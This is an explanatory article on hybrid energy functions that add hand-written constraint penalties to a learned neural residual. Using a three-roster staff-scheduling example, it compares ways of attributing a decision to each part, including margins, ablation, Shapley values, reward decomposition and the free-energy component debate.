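# Which part decides when a model adds hand-written constraints to a learned energy term?

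## What is a hybrid energy function, and why do people build one?

A hybrid energy function scores answers using two parts, one written by people and one learned from data by a neural network. It gives every possible answer a single number, called the energy, and a model that uses it picks the answer with the lowest energy. For a work schedule, the written part might add a set penalty for each missing hour of rest and another for each shift that nobody covers, and anyone can read those penalties. The learned part adds another number, but a reader can't tell from inspecting the network why one schedule gets 0.5 and another gets 4.

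Researchers have built models with this or a similar structure to analyse text, plan supply chains and search for new materials. The models have several names, and their parts don't always fit together in the same way, so it helps to start with the simplest version.

### Energy and inference

LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006), in *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, describe energy as a measure of compatibility. The function $E(x,y)$ is small when a candidate answer $y$ fits an input $x$ and large when it doesn't. Inference, the step at which the model decides, holds $x$ fixed and looks for the $y$ with the smallest energy. A computer can score all the answers when a photograph has six possible labels, but when the answer could be any English sentence, it needs a search procedure, which may not find the true minimum.

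Training is a different minimisation. It adjusts the energy function so that correct answers get lower energy than wrong ones, and the quantity it minimises is the loss, a measure of how badly the function does on the training examples. A written rule can go into either place. Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints*, compare the two options for classifiers, models that assign one label out of a fixed set. A penalty in the loss discourages rule-breaking during training, but once training ends the trained model decides alone. A penalty at inference takes part in every decision. Only the second arrangement gives a hybrid energy function, which in its simplest form is

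$$E(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,v_k(x,y)+R(x,y).$$

The violation $v_k(x,y)$ is the amount by which answer $y$ breaks constraint $k$, and it is zero when $y$ respects the constraint. The penalty weight $w_k \ge 0$ is the energy added per unit of violation. Each product $w_k v_k$ is called an explicit term, or penalty. The learned residual $R$ is the neural part of the energy function and covers whatever the explicit terms leave out.

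A constraint that enters the sum in this way is a soft constraint. The model can still choose an answer that violates it, but the violation adds a penalty to that answer's energy. A hard constraint removes violating answers from the choice.

### Three rosters

Take a scheduler that has to pick one of three staff rosters. Missing rest costs 2 per hour and an uncovered slot costs 3.

| Roster | Violation | Explicit terms | Learned residual | Total energy |
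|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one uncovered slot | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| B | one hour of rest missing | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| C | none | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The scheduler picks B. Roster C breaks no rule and loses anyway.

The numbers in the two middle columns may not share a unit. A manager chose the 2 and the 3, while the residual's values came from training. LeCun and colleagues warn that energies are uncalibrated, so nothing guarantees that the scales of two separately trained models match when someone combines them. The same concern applies to a hand-set penalty used alongside a network. If training had produced the same residual at half the size, it would still rank the rosters identically, but the totals would be 4, 2.25 and 2, and the scheduler would pick C. So "2 per hour" doesn't show how much rest affects the choice unless we also know how widely the residual varies.

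### From energies to probabilities

Some of these models return a probability for each answer, and the usual conversion is the Gibbs distribution:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{-E(x,y)}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}e^{-E(x,y')}.$$

Lower energy means higher probability. $Z$, called the normaliser or partition function, is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. For the rosters, the probabilities are about 6% for A, 77% for B and 17% for C.

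Because energies add, their exponentials multiply. One missing hour of rest multiplies a roster's numerator by $e^{-2}$, about 0.14, and one uncovered slot multiplies it by $e^{-3}$, about 0.05. An infinite penalty weight would multiply it by zero, which is equivalent to a hard constraint.

$Z$ is the same for every answer to a given input, so it cancels when two answers are compared, and picking the best one doesn't require it. This helps because the sum is often infeasible to compute. With ten workers and twenty shifts, there are already $10^{20}$ ways to put one worker on each shift. Partly for this reason, LeCun and colleagues advise against probabilistic modelling where the application doesn't need it. Rescaling the energies also changes the probabilities without changing which answer is best. Doubling every energy in the table changes neither the rules nor the ranking, so B still wins,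 but its probability rises from 77% to about 95%.

### Where the form comes from

The additive form predates its use with neural networks. *Learning and Inference with Constraints* (Chang, Ratinov and colleagues, 2008) developed it for language tasks such as information extraction, and *Structured learning with constrained conditional models* (Chang, Ratinov and Roth, 2012) did so at greater length. The model scores each answer by taking a weighted sum of learned features and subtracting, for each constraint, a penalty times the degree of violation. Higher scores are better. The degree of violation is the number of positions in a sequence at which the answer breaks the constraint. With the sign reversed, this is the formula above, except that the learned part is linear, so a person could, with patience, read its weights, which isn't possible with a neural residual.

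Srikumar and Roth (2023), in *The Integer Linear Programming Inference Cookbook*, show how to put such a penalty into an integer linear program, a problem of choosing whole-number values (here yes-or-no decisions) that maximise a weighted sum under linear inequalities. The weights typically come from a learned model. Their method softens a constraint by adding a yes-or-no variable that must equal 1 exactly when the answer breaks the constraint, then subtracting the penalty times that variable from the score. The penalty is the same however badly the constraint is broken, so a roster with one hour too little rest would lose as many points as a roster with five hours too little.

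Hinge-loss Markov random fields, which Bach, Broecheler and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic* for variables between 0 and 1, instead measure how far a constraint is from being satisfied. For a constraint $\ell(y)\le 0$, the penalty is $w\max\{\ell(y),0\}$. If the rest rule requires 11 hours, a roster that gives 10 has a violation of 1, and a roster that gives 12 has a violation of 0, so extra rest earns no credit. Bach and colleagues also work out what happens when one term pushes a variable towards 0 with weight $w_1$ and another pushes it towards 1 with weight $w_2$. With plain hinges, the variable goes all the way to the value favoured by the heavier term, however small the difference in weight. With squared hinges, it settles at $w_2/(w_1+w_2)$, so weights of 3 and 1 give 0.25. The shape of the penalty, as well as its weight,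 can therefore affect whether a rule is overridden completely or only partly. Every term in this family is a constraint that a person can read, though, so these models have no residual in the sense used here.

*NeuPSL* (Pryor, Dickens and colleagues, 2022) brought neural networks into this line of work with neural-symbolic energy-based models. In one of its examples, a network classifies the animal in one photograph, other evidence suggests that a second photograph shows the same animal, and a weighted rule then favours the same species for both. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (Dickens, Pryor and colleagues, 2024) defines the energy as a composition, in which the network's output enters the symbolic part as a variable, as a parameter or as the choice of the rule itself. In *Convex and Bilevel Optimization for Neural-Symbolic Inference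 and Learning* (Dickens, Gao and colleagues, 2024), inference first computes the network's outputs and then minimises the energy over the answers. A person can read the rule in such a model but needs the network's output to know how large a penalty it will give. Because the energy is a composition rather than a sum of a rule and a residual, results from these models should be applied to the additive form only with care.

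A closer match comes from materials science. The search method in *Extended Factorization Machine Annealing for Rapid Discovery of Transparent Conducting Materials* (2025) minimises

$$\alpha\,\hat y+\beta\,\Psi_{\text{lagrange}}+\gamma\,\Psi_{\text{hopfield}},$$

where $\hat y$ is a learned prediction of a property such as formation energy, and the second term penalises broken constraints, for example proportions that fail to add up to 1. The learned model is a factorization machine, a kind of regression on pairs of inputs, and simpler than a deep network. The third term stabilises good solutions that the search found earlier. It is neither a rule nor a prediction, and it makes the point that a working energy function need not divide neatly into two parts.

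### What each part is for

The explicit terms encode what people already know. Chang and colleagues give the example of two types of entity that can't occur in the same document. To learn this from data, a model would need a link between every pair of variables, or about $n^2$ links for $n$ variables, even though its designer could write the rule in one line. Their experiments used only about ten constraints, while a feature set may contain thousands of features. Keeping the constraints separate also lets people add a rule to a trained model without retraining it, which matters when training is expensive. Chang and colleagues defend the separation mostly on practical grounds. They admit that the line between a constraint and a feature is "neither obvious nor natural", and that a designer could sometimes get the same behaviour by fixing feature weights by hand.

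Wang and colleagues prove that, for classifiers, adding a hand-written constraint at inference can reduce a model's expected error if and only if the model violates the constraint more than the true answers do. True answers sometimes violate a constraint because rules have exceptions, and Wang and colleagues call such a constraint noisy. These exceptions are the usual reason for choosing a soft constraint. For example, a hospital may prefer a roster with one short rest to a roster with no surgeon.

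Chang and colleagues let the designer choose the penalty weight, and suggest setting it to infinity for a rule the designer is confident about. *Learning Soft Linear Constraints with Application to Citation Field Extraction* (2014) instead describes a way to learn the penalties from data, on top of a sequence-labelling model. People can still read the rule, but they no longer choose its penalty.

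An explicit term can be readable and still incomplete, because it covers only what its formula measures. For example, *Polyconvex neural-network surrogates with learned paired directional features for anisotropic hyperelastic homogenization* (2026) models the energy that an elastic material stores when it deforms. It adds hand-written terms to a learned one to make the energy grow as the deformation becomes extreme. A term that depends only on the change in area doesn't respond to a deformation that changes the shape and keeps the area, so the model includes a second written term for distortion. In mechanics, somebody can prove that the gap exists and close it, but a rule about rest periods comes with no such proof.

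The residual captures effects that nobody could write down, such as a certain night team working badly without its senior nurse, or people on one ward repeatedly swapping a particular shift. Sometimes it replaces a term that people could write down but that would take too long to compute. *EnerGNN* (Triantafyllou and Papathanasiou, 2026) plans the supply chain of a cell therapy made separately for each patient, deciding which of 16 candidate facilities to open. The cost of any choice is defined exactly by the cheapest patient schedule over 130 days with those facilities, but finding that schedule means solving another large optimisation problem for every choice. A graph neural network therefore learns an energy that approximates the ranking of these choices, and an exact solver minimises the learned energy under hard constraints. The results were within 0.05% of the reference solutions on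 average, and the method was 17.4 times faster than solving the whole problem at once.

All the written rules in that system are hard constraints when it makes a decision, so it never weighs a penalty against the learned energy. But Triantafyllou and Papathanasiou also train the network on candidates that break the rules, with a target energy of $\log(1+\nu)$, where $\nu$ is the size of the violation. The network therefore learns an approximation of the rules that the solver enforces exactly. In an additive hybrid, a residual trained this way would penalize violations a second time, and nobody could read that second penalty directly.

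The scheduler's residual might contain something like this too, but the table doesn't show it. The table does show that the model returned the roster with the lowest total, as designed, and that the rest rule was outweighed. How much did the written terms contribute to the choice of B, and how much did the residual? Would anyone have noticed that the rule was outweighed if the scheduler had printed only the chosen roster?

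Roster B is an example of an override. The learned residual led the model to choose an answer that violates a constraint, even though another answer satisfied all of them. In a bypass, the recorded violation is zero, but the learned part still defeats the constraint's purpose. This would happen if, for example, a learned component counted an on-call hour as rest.

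## How much of a single decision is owed to each part?

One way to divide the credit for roster B is by each part's share of its energy. The explicit terms supply 2 of the 2.5 and the learned residual supplies 0.5. The rules account for 80% of the energy, so by this measure they mostly decided.

The residual decided the choice of B. Higher energy counts against an answer, and the rules add 2 to B for its missing hour of rest and nothing to C, so C would have won on the rules alone. B won because the residual adds only 0.5 to B but 4 to C. A term can therefore make up most of the chosen answer's energy even when the model chose that answer in spite of the term.

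The percentage is also arbitrary. Suppose we add 10 to the residual of every roster. The totals become 15, 12.5 and 14. B still beats C by 1.5, and the probabilities stay the same because the numerators and the normaliser all shrink by the same factor. But the rules now account for 2 out of 12.5, which is 16%. If we instead subtract 2 from every residual, B's total falls to 0.5 and the rules account for 400% of it. A training loss that only compares answers with one another doesn't determine this constant, so two training runs could produce schedulers that make identical decisions but have very different percentages.

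Differences between energies don't have this problem. All the measures below compare B, or the scheduler that chose it, with some alternative, and they give different results mainly because they use different alternatives.

### The margin, term by term

The simplest comparison is with one rejected roster, the foil. The margin is the energy of the foil minus the energy of the chosen answer. For a chosen answer $y^*$ and a foil $y'$,

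$$E(x,y')-E(x,y^*)=\sum_k w_k\,[v_k(x,y')-v_k(x,y^*)]+[R(x,y')-R(x,y^*)].$$

This identity is exact and has one difference for each term. Any constant in the residual cancels. Positive differences favour the chosen answer over the foil. The table gives the differences for B against each of the other two rosters and lists the two rules separately.

| Foil | Rest rule | Coverage rule | Residual | Margin |
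|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | −2 | 0 | +3.5 | +1.5 |
| A | −2 | +3 | +1.5 | +2.5 |

B is 2 worse than C on the rules but 3.5 better on the residual, so the learned residual overrode the written rules. A scheduler that printed this comparison next to its chosen roster would have shown this immediately. B is better than A on both the rules, by 1, and the residual, by 1.5, so that comparison doesn't reveal the override. Both comparisons are correct, but anyone who read only the second would conclude that the written and learned parts agreed.

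The right foil depends on the question. The runner-up is a sensible default for judging how close the decision was, but to tell whether the model overrode a rule, the winner should be compared with the best answer that satisfies every constraint. Roster C is both, but in a larger problem the runner-up will often break the same rule as the winner, and comparing the two would hide the override. Finding the best compliant answer takes a second search, with the constraints made hard. If that search stops early at a mediocre compliant roster, the foil's energy is too high and the override looks more decisive than it was.

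How the terms are grouped also matters. The +1 for the rules against A is the sum of −2 for rest and +3 for coverage. A report with a single line for "the rules" would omit the fact that B shortens somebody's rest.

### The same subtraction in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers use this arithmetic to explain trained agents. Such an agent learns from rewards to estimate a Q-value for each available action, which is the total reward it expects to collect from then on, usually with later rewards counting for less. It then takes the action with the highest Q-value. An observer learns about as little from a lone Q-value as from a lone energy. Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, therefore labelled each reward with a type and trained a separate Q-function for each type, with the separate values summing to the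 overall Q-value. Their reward difference explanation subtracts the foil's values from the chosen action's, type by type. This is the margin by term with the order of subtraction reversed, because the agent chooses the highest Q-value rather than the lowest energy.

Erwig and colleagues give the example of an agent that crosses a grid to collect fruit while lightning strikes at random and can end the game. It has nine reward types, one for each fruit location and one for lightning. In one state the agent preferred moving right to moving up. Four reward types favoured up, by 0.20 in total, but the three largest advantages of moving right added up to 0.22. Those three are enough to explain the choice, because any further advantages could only widen the lead. Erwig and colleagues call the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages a minimal sufficient explanation. For right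 against left, the advantage from a single fruit location, 0.14, outweighed disadvantages of about 0.12. One reward type was enough for the vast majority of action pairs.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) added the chosen action's disadvantages to the explanation. Its procedure sums the disadvantages, then collects advantages from the largest down until their total exceeds that sum. It then removes the smallest advantage it collected and finds the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs the rest, which shows why the explanation needed every advantage in it.

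For B against C, the procedure sets the residual against the rest rule. For B against A, it sets the coverage rule against the rest rule, because the 3 for coverage alone outweighs the 2 for rest. The explanation omits the residual's 1.5, although without it the margin would be 1 instead of 2.5. If the designer reports the rules as one line, B has no disadvantage against A. Juozapaitis and colleagues leave the explanation empty in that case and interpret this as the agent believing that the chosen action is better in all respects. B would then be reported as having no disadvantage even though its roster is missing an hour of rest.

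These explanations are short because each deals with only one alternative. Erwig and colleagues contrast them with earlier work that had to prove an action better than every alternative. They expect those proofs to be much longer, since an action can beat different alternatives for different reasons. In the roster example, the coverage rule is enough to explain why B beats A, and the residual is enough to explain why B beats C, but proving that B is the best of all requires both.

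A designer can write every part of an objective and still be surprised by which part determines a decision. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents to land a simulated rocket, with a reward of 100 for a safe landing, a penalty of 100 for a crash, penalties for using fuel, and several shaping rewards, which a designer adds to guide learning (for example, a reward for getting closer to the pad). When they examined the parts separately, they found that the shaping rewards for speed and distance almost entirely determined whether the agent fired its main engine near the pad, where avoiding a crash ought to matter most. The true reward had hardly any influence there or at most other decision points. People wrote all of these rewards, so the result is not evidence about whether a network tends to outweigh a rule.

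The split is only as good as the components, though. One of the training methods that Juozapaitis and colleagues tested updates each Q-function as if the agent would go on to pursue only that type of reward. In a small grid world, the resulting agent stood directly below a treasure and walked into the wall until the episode ended. Its gold component predicted that it could still go back for the gold, and its treasure component predicted that it could still take the treasure afterwards. The predictions failed together because each was made for an agent with a single goal, while the real agent had several. An additive energy avoids this problem as long as every term scores the same complete roster. It would fail in the same way if a designer minimised each part separately and then added the two minima. The rules reach their minimum of 0 at C and the residual reaches its minimum of 0.5 at B,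 but no roster has a total energy of 0.5.

### Can people use these explanations?

For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four quadrants of the map at each of 14 decision points. They predicted each choice, then saw what the agent did, along with any explanation their group received. One group got no explanation. A second got saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game map to which the network's output was most sensitive. A third got bars showing the predicted reward of each of six types for each action, and a fourth got both. At the end, everyone described in writing how the agent made decisions, and the researchers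 scored the descriptions.

People who saw both displays wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Everyone who saw reward bars, pooled together, also did significantly better than everyone who didn't (p = 0.012), and the same comparison for saliency maps came close to significance (p = 0.086). But neither display significantly beat the control group on its own. The most interesting result for auditing is that only eight participants noticed a fault in the agent, and all eight had seen the reward bars. The agent predicted heavy penalties for damaging its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, a leftover from training, when it had sometimes attacked at random.

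Participants did much worse at prediction. No group improved over the 14 decisions. When the agent's choice was counter-intuitive, no group did better than random guessing, and on one such decision everyone in the bars-only group was wrong. On three other decisions, the group with both displays predicted worst and the group with no explanation predicted best. Overload probably explains some of this, since the group with both displays ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

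The participants saw separate bars for each action and had to do the subtraction in their heads, so the study tests reward decomposition directly and reward difference explanations only indirectly. It also used a toy game in which every bar had a meaningful name, such as "enemy fort destroyed". For the scheduler, the bars would be labelled "rest", "coverage" and, for the one that decided the outcome, "learned residual". The reader would have the complete arithmetic but still wouldn't know why the network scored C so badly. A display of this kind is therefore likely to help people notice that the network outweighed a rule, but the study gives no evidence that it would help them predict next week's roster.

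### Removing a part

In ablation, we remove one part of the energy, minimise again, and check whether the decision changes. This doesn't require a foil. Without the residual, rosters A, B and C score 3, 2 and 0, so the scheduler picks C. Without the rules, they score 2, 0.5 and 4, so it still picks B. The residual was therefore necessary for this decision, but the rules, taken together, were not. Adding 10 to every roster's energy, which distorted the percentages, has no effect here because it doesn't change which one has the lowest energy.

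The rules affect this decision, but an engineer who removes both at once won't see that, because the scheduler picks B with both rules or with neither. If someone removes only the coverage rule, A has a total energy of 2, B 2.5 and C 4, so the scheduler picks A. The remaining rest rule adds 2 to B for its missing hour and nothing to A. With both rules in place, the coverage rule more than cancels that advantage for A. With neither, the scheduler picks B because the residual gives it lower energy than A.

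Ablation can also miss influence when two parts agree. Suppose C becomes unavailable, leaving A and B. B scores better under the rules alone (3 to 2) and under the residual alone (2 to 0.5). Each part looks dispensable because removing it leaves the other, which is enough to select B. Removing both would leave the scheduler with no basis for choosing.

A single ablation gives only a yes or a no, so the answer would be the same if B had beaten C by a thousandth instead of 1.5. Repeating the ablation over thousands of decisions produces an agreement rate, which is more informative but describes the scheduler in general rather than this roster. Removing the network from a finished scheduler also isn't the same as building one without it, because people who knew there would be no network might have written other rules or chosen other penalties.

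### Shapley values

Ablation takes a part out of a finished model. One could equally start with an empty model and put the parts in, and then a part's effect may depend on what is already there. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with this by averaging over every order. The theory calls the parts players and has them join one at a time. Every set of players $S$ has a value $v(S)$, which can be any number that someone wants to explain. A player's marginal contribution is the amount by which the value changes when that player joins, and its Shapley value is the average of its marginal contributions over all $n!$ orders in which $n$ players could join:

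$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\bigl[v(S_i\cup\{i\})-v(S_i)\bigr].$$

Here $S_i$ is the set of players that joined before player $i$. The Shapley values of all the players add up to the value of the full set minus the value of the empty set.

To divide credit for the decision itself, let $v(S)$ be the chance that the scheduler picks B using only the parts in $S$. With no parts, all the rosters tie at zero and it picks at random, so the chance is 1/3. The chance is 0 with the rules alone, and 1 with the residual alone or with both parts. Adding the rules first lowers the chance by 1/3, and adding them second changes nothing, so their Shapley value is the average, −1/6. The residual raises the chance by 2/3 if added first and by 1 if added second, so its Shapley value is 5/6. The two values sum to 2/3, which is the rise from 1/3 to 1. They quantify the ablation result, and the method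 also splits the credit between two parts that agree, where ablation would give neither of them any.

If the value is the margin against a fixed foil, Shapley values add nothing new. The margin is a sum, so the rules contribute −2 against C and the residual contributes +3.5, whichever is added first. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) proves more generally that when a function is a constant plus a separate function of each input, the attribution doesn't depend on the path from the starting point to the end.

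The attribution still depends on the starting point. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) defines an attribution relative to a reference point, or baseline, which for the margin is the foil. Someone with no particular foil in mind might use the average of the three rosters, which has 1.67 in explicit penalties and a residual of 2.17. Against that baseline, B is 0.33 worse on the rules and 1.67 better on the residual. These are the averages of its differences from A, from C and from itself. A baseline of zero energy gives the 2 and the 0.5 from the start of this section, so the misleading percentages also come from Shapley values, but with a baseline that doesn't correspond to any roster.

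An exact calculation also takes more computation as parts are added, because it requires a value for every subset of players. Two parts have four subsets, but a scheduler with ten separate rules and a residual has $2^{11}$, or 2,048. Attributing the decision itself requires another minimisation for each subset.

### Probabilities don't split the way energies do

Some models report how probable each answer is, and then it's natural to ask how much of B's 77% comes from each part. Energies add, so one might expect the logarithm of the probability to split as well. It doesn't, because of the normaliser:

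$$\log p(B)=-E(B)-\log Z.$$

The first piece splits into a 2 and a 0.5. $Z$ is a sum over all the rosters, so its logarithm doesn't split into separate terms.

The model divides every energy by a temperature $T$ before it computes probabilities. The numbers below use $T=1$, as does the formula in the previous section. With neither part, every roster has a probability of 1/3. The rules alone lower B's probability to 11%, because C gets most of the probability. The residual alone raises it to 80%, and both together give 77%. Adding the rules therefore changes $\log p(B)$ by −1.07 if they are added first, and by −0.04 if they are added after the residual.

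The reason for the gap is clear from the individual probabilities. With only the residual in place, A has 18% and C has 2%. Adding the rules then takes about 11 points from A, whose penalty is even larger than B's, and adds about 15 to C, so B ends up only 3 points lower. Without the residual, the same rules make C by far the most likely and cut B's probability by two thirds.

Averaging the two orders gives Shapley values of −0.56 for the rules and +1.39 for the residual. There are other reasonable ways to get from nothing to the full model, and the best known is Integrated Gradients. It is the main example of what *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls path methods, which average gradients along a continuous path from the baseline, whereas Shapley values average marginal contributions over sets of players. For the scheduler, the simplest path scales both parts by the same factor,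 which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. This amounts to cooling the model from infinite temperature, where all rosters are equally likely, to a temperature of 1. Adding up each part's effect along the path gives −0.35 for the rules and +1.18 for the residual.

| How the parts enter | Rules | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | −1.07 | +1.90 | +0.83 |
| Residual first | −0.04 | +0.87 | +0.83 |
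| Average of the two orders (Shapley) | −0.56 | +1.39 | +0.83 |
| Both together, smoothly | −0.35 | +1.18 | +0.83 |

Every row accounts for the whole change, so a correct total is no evidence that a split is the right one. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) makes the same point about Integrated Gradients, applied to the gap between two runs of a forecasting system. The attributions add up to the gap, but another path may allocate it differently. In the scheduler, all four rows show that the rules made B less probable, but the largest estimate of that effect is more than 20 times the smallest.

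The difficulty disappears when we compare only B and C. $Z$ cancels in the ratio of their probabilities, so the logarithm of that ratio is the margin, 1.5, which splits into −2 and +3.5 regardless of order.

### The chemists' dispute

Chemists argued about this problem in the 1990s. The free energy of a molecular system is, up to a factor of temperature, minus the logarithm of $Z$, where $Z$ sums over all the arrangements of the system's atoms. Differences in free energy determine, for example, how tightly a drug binds to a protein. The energy inside $Z$ is a sum of named terms, such as the electrostatic forces and the van der Waals forces (the short-range attraction and repulsion between atoms), and drug designers want to know which term makes a molecule bind. The models in that dispute had no neural residual, but the mathematics is the same.

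In 1994 Alan Mark and Wilfred van Gunsteren argued that a free energy generally cannot be divided among the terms of the energy. *Fundamentals of drug design from a biophysical viewpoint* (van Gunsteren, King and Mark, 1994) gives the reasoning. If the energy is a sum of two terms, the average energy is the sum of their averages. But the free energy depends on the average of an exponential, and the exponential of a sum is a product. The average of a product equals the product of the averages only when the factors are uncorrelated, for instance because the two terms act on different coordinates. Otherwise, part of the free energy depends on both terms and can't be assigned to either. For a scheduler, the exception would be if the rules concerned only the day shift and the residual concerned only the night shift.

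Chemists had been calculating components anyway, using a method called thermodynamic integration. It gradually changes a parameter to turn one simulated system into another and adds up the average change in energy along the way, which can be split by term. But van Gunsteren and colleagues point out that the researcher chooses how each term depends on the parameter, and a different choice gives different components, so they call a detailed analysis of the components "meaningless". Zacharias and Straatsma (1995), in *Path dependence of free energy components in thermodynamic integration*, showed this effect for ethanol and ethane in water and concluded that chemists should generally interpret such components with care.

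Martin Karplus and his collaborators defended the practice. Boresch, Archontis and Karplus (1994), in *Free energy simulations*, analyzed the change of a chloride ion into a bromide ion in water and argued that the components are "meaningful", even though they depend on the path. Boresch and Karplus (1995), in *The Meaning of Component Analysis*, accepted that this dependence calls for care, but argued that a path which changes all the terms linearly and at the same time is better justified than an arbitrary one, because it separates the components symmetrically. They also argued that the freedom to choose a path is useful, because different paths describe different processes, and illustrated this by reinterpreting Mark and van Gunsteren's simulation of azurin, a bacterial protein.

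*Cumulant expansion of the free energy* (1996) then traced the whole disagreement between paths to the leftover term, which it calls the coupling. If the terms change one after another, one of them absorbs all of the coupling, but if they change together, they share it by a rule that treats them alike. The same is true of the rosters, where the coupling is the gap between −1.07 and −0.04, or 1.03. Whichever part comes last gets all of it. The Shapley average gives each part half, while the smooth path gives the rules 0.72 and the residual 0.31, so a rule can treat the parts alike and still give them unequal amounts.

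To a first approximation, the coupling is the negative of the covariance between the explicit penalties and the residual across the rosters. That covariance is −1.28, so the estimate is 1.28, compared with the true value of 1.03. The covariance is negative because the two rosters that break rules have low residuals and the one that obeys them has a high residual. The coupling is large here because the written and learned parts favor different rosters, which is when people most want to know which part decided.

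The two camps agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about whether a number that depends on a chosen path is worth having. In *When Are Free-Energy Components Meaningful*, Smith and van Gunsteren (1994) proposed a practical test: estimate the coupling before trusting the components. The coupling was strong in their example, the difference between two phenols in water, and they argued that most chemical and biological systems would have some. The roster probabilities do badly on this test, because their coupling of 1.03 is larger than the total change of 0.83 to be divided among the parts. Despite these objections, Bren, Florián and colleagues (2007), in *Do all pieces make a whole?*, were still working on additive contributions more than a decade later.

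For a hybrid energy function, Boresch and Karplus have the stronger argument in one common case, when the path follows the order in which the parts were actually added. If a hospital ran the learned scheduler for a year and then added the rules without retraining it, −0.04 correctly measures what adding them did to B's chances. If the rules came first and the hospital later bought a network, the network's contribution is +1.90. If the parts were introduced together, there is no historical order to follow, and Mark and van Gunsteren's warning applies in full. A developer can still report a Shapley value for the probability in that case, but should state the baseline and give the results for both orders next to the average.

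### Which measure fits which question

A nurse who lost an hour of rest will ask why she didn't get roster C. Her question can be answered with the margin by term, which needs no assumption beyond the choice of foil. Her manager may want to know whether the hospital would still have chosen roster B without the network's score. Ablation shows that it would not. He would also need to remove the rules one at a time before calling any of them irrelevant.

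Shapley values are for someone who has to divide an outcome among the parts with nothing left over, such as an auditor when several teams each own one term. They depend on a baseline and, for probabilities, on an averaging convention, so nobody can check the values unless the auditor states these choices. If the hospital wants to know how large the penalty for a missing hour would have to be for C to win, it needs the critical weight, which is a property of the penalty and not a share of the decision.

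## Over many decisions, how often does each part decide?

A hospital that runs the scheduler every week for twenty wards makes about a thousand decisions a year. Its managers will want to know whether the residual outweighs the rules twice a year or twice a week, and they can't learn that from roster B alone. The obvious approach is to repeat the ablation on every decision and count how often the choice stays the same. Researchers have developed this approach furthest for a kind of image classifier.

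### Agreement with the learned channel switched off

In a concept bottleneck model, a network first predicts concepts that people have named, such as whiskers and a tail. A second stage, often a weighted sum, then turns those concepts into a label such as "cat". The list of concepts usually leaves out something that matters, which lowers accuracy, so many designers add a side channel that carries extra, unnamed information. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, warn that an unconstrained side channel can make a user's corrections less effective, because correcting a wrongly predicted concept often doesn't change the side channel.

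Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model relies on this channel. They run it in two modes. Default mode is normal operation. In bottleneck mode, the side channel gets a value that doesn't depend on the photograph, such as its average over the training data, so only the concepts carry information about the case at hand. If $y_i$ and $\bar y_i$ are the predictions for input $i$ in the two modes, the Sidechannel Independence Score is

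$$\mathrm{SIS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[y_i=\bar y_i],$$

the fraction of inputs on which the prediction stays the same. A score of 1 means that removing the side channel never changed a prediction.

An older measure, the completeness score, estimates how much of the information about the label the concepts contain, rather than how often they decide the output. Debot and Marra point out that a model can get a perfect score while ignoring its concepts, if the side channel carries the same information in a form that nobody can read.

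The experiments covered five architectures and two datasets. CelebA has 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and the models had to predict whether a person was male, young or attractive from attributes such as blond hair, which aren't enough to determine the answer. In MNIST-Addition, the models had to add two handwritten digits. The concepts identify the digits, so they contain everything the task requires. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on MNIST-Addition when they were flexible enough to compute the sum from the digits. These models relied on a side channel they didn't need, and nothing in their training discouraged it.

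Debot and Marra then added a training penalty for differences between the two modes, which raised the scores. For a model with a linear final layer on CelebA, the best accuracy fell from 84.94% to 84.75% with the penalty, and the largest weights moved from unnamed side-channel neurons to concepts such as grey hair. This comparison uses the most accurate version of each kind, so it shows the end of the trade-off where little accuracy is lost.

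On MNIST-Addition, the linear model was either accurate but dependent on the side channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate. A weighted sum can't express every combination of concepts. For example, it can't compute a label that is true when exactly one of two concepts is true, so the side channel has to supply the combination. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the learned part contains knowledge people lacked. If a ward wants its two trainees on the same shift or both off, and the written terms only score each person separately, the learned part has to handle a preference that everyone on the ward could have stated.

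None of these models minimises an energy with hand-written constraints. The closest one in the experiments adds two learned predictions, one from the concepts and one from the side channel, and trains the concept part to predict the label by itself. This raised the score only slightly, which is some evidence that adding a readable part to an unreadable one isn't enough to make the readable part decide.

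### The same score for an energy function

The score can be applied to a hybrid energy function by setting the residual to a constant, minimising the explicit terms alone, and checking whether the answer is the same. Any constant works if it's the same for every answer. Averaging the residual over past weeks would be closer to Debot and Marra's procedure, but each pattern of shifts would keep its own average, so a learned penalty on split shifts would remain.

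Ties are the main difficulty. Suppose 40 rosters break no rule in a given week. All 40 have an explicit energy of zero, so the software returns the first in its list or a random one. A scheduler that uses the residual only to choose among those 40 will match a random pick one time in 40, so it would score 2.5% even though the residual never overrode a rule.

The remedy is to count a match whenever the chosen roster is among those with the lowest explicit energy. If some roster satisfies every constraint and all the penalty weights are positive, the lowest-energy rosters are exactly the compliant ones, so every mismatch is an override. In a week when no roster complies, a mismatch means only that the scheduler chose a roster with a larger penalty than necessary, so those weeks need a separate count. The number of tied rosters should also be recorded, because if 40,000 rosters comply, the residual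 determines almost everything about a nurse's week even though no rule is broken.

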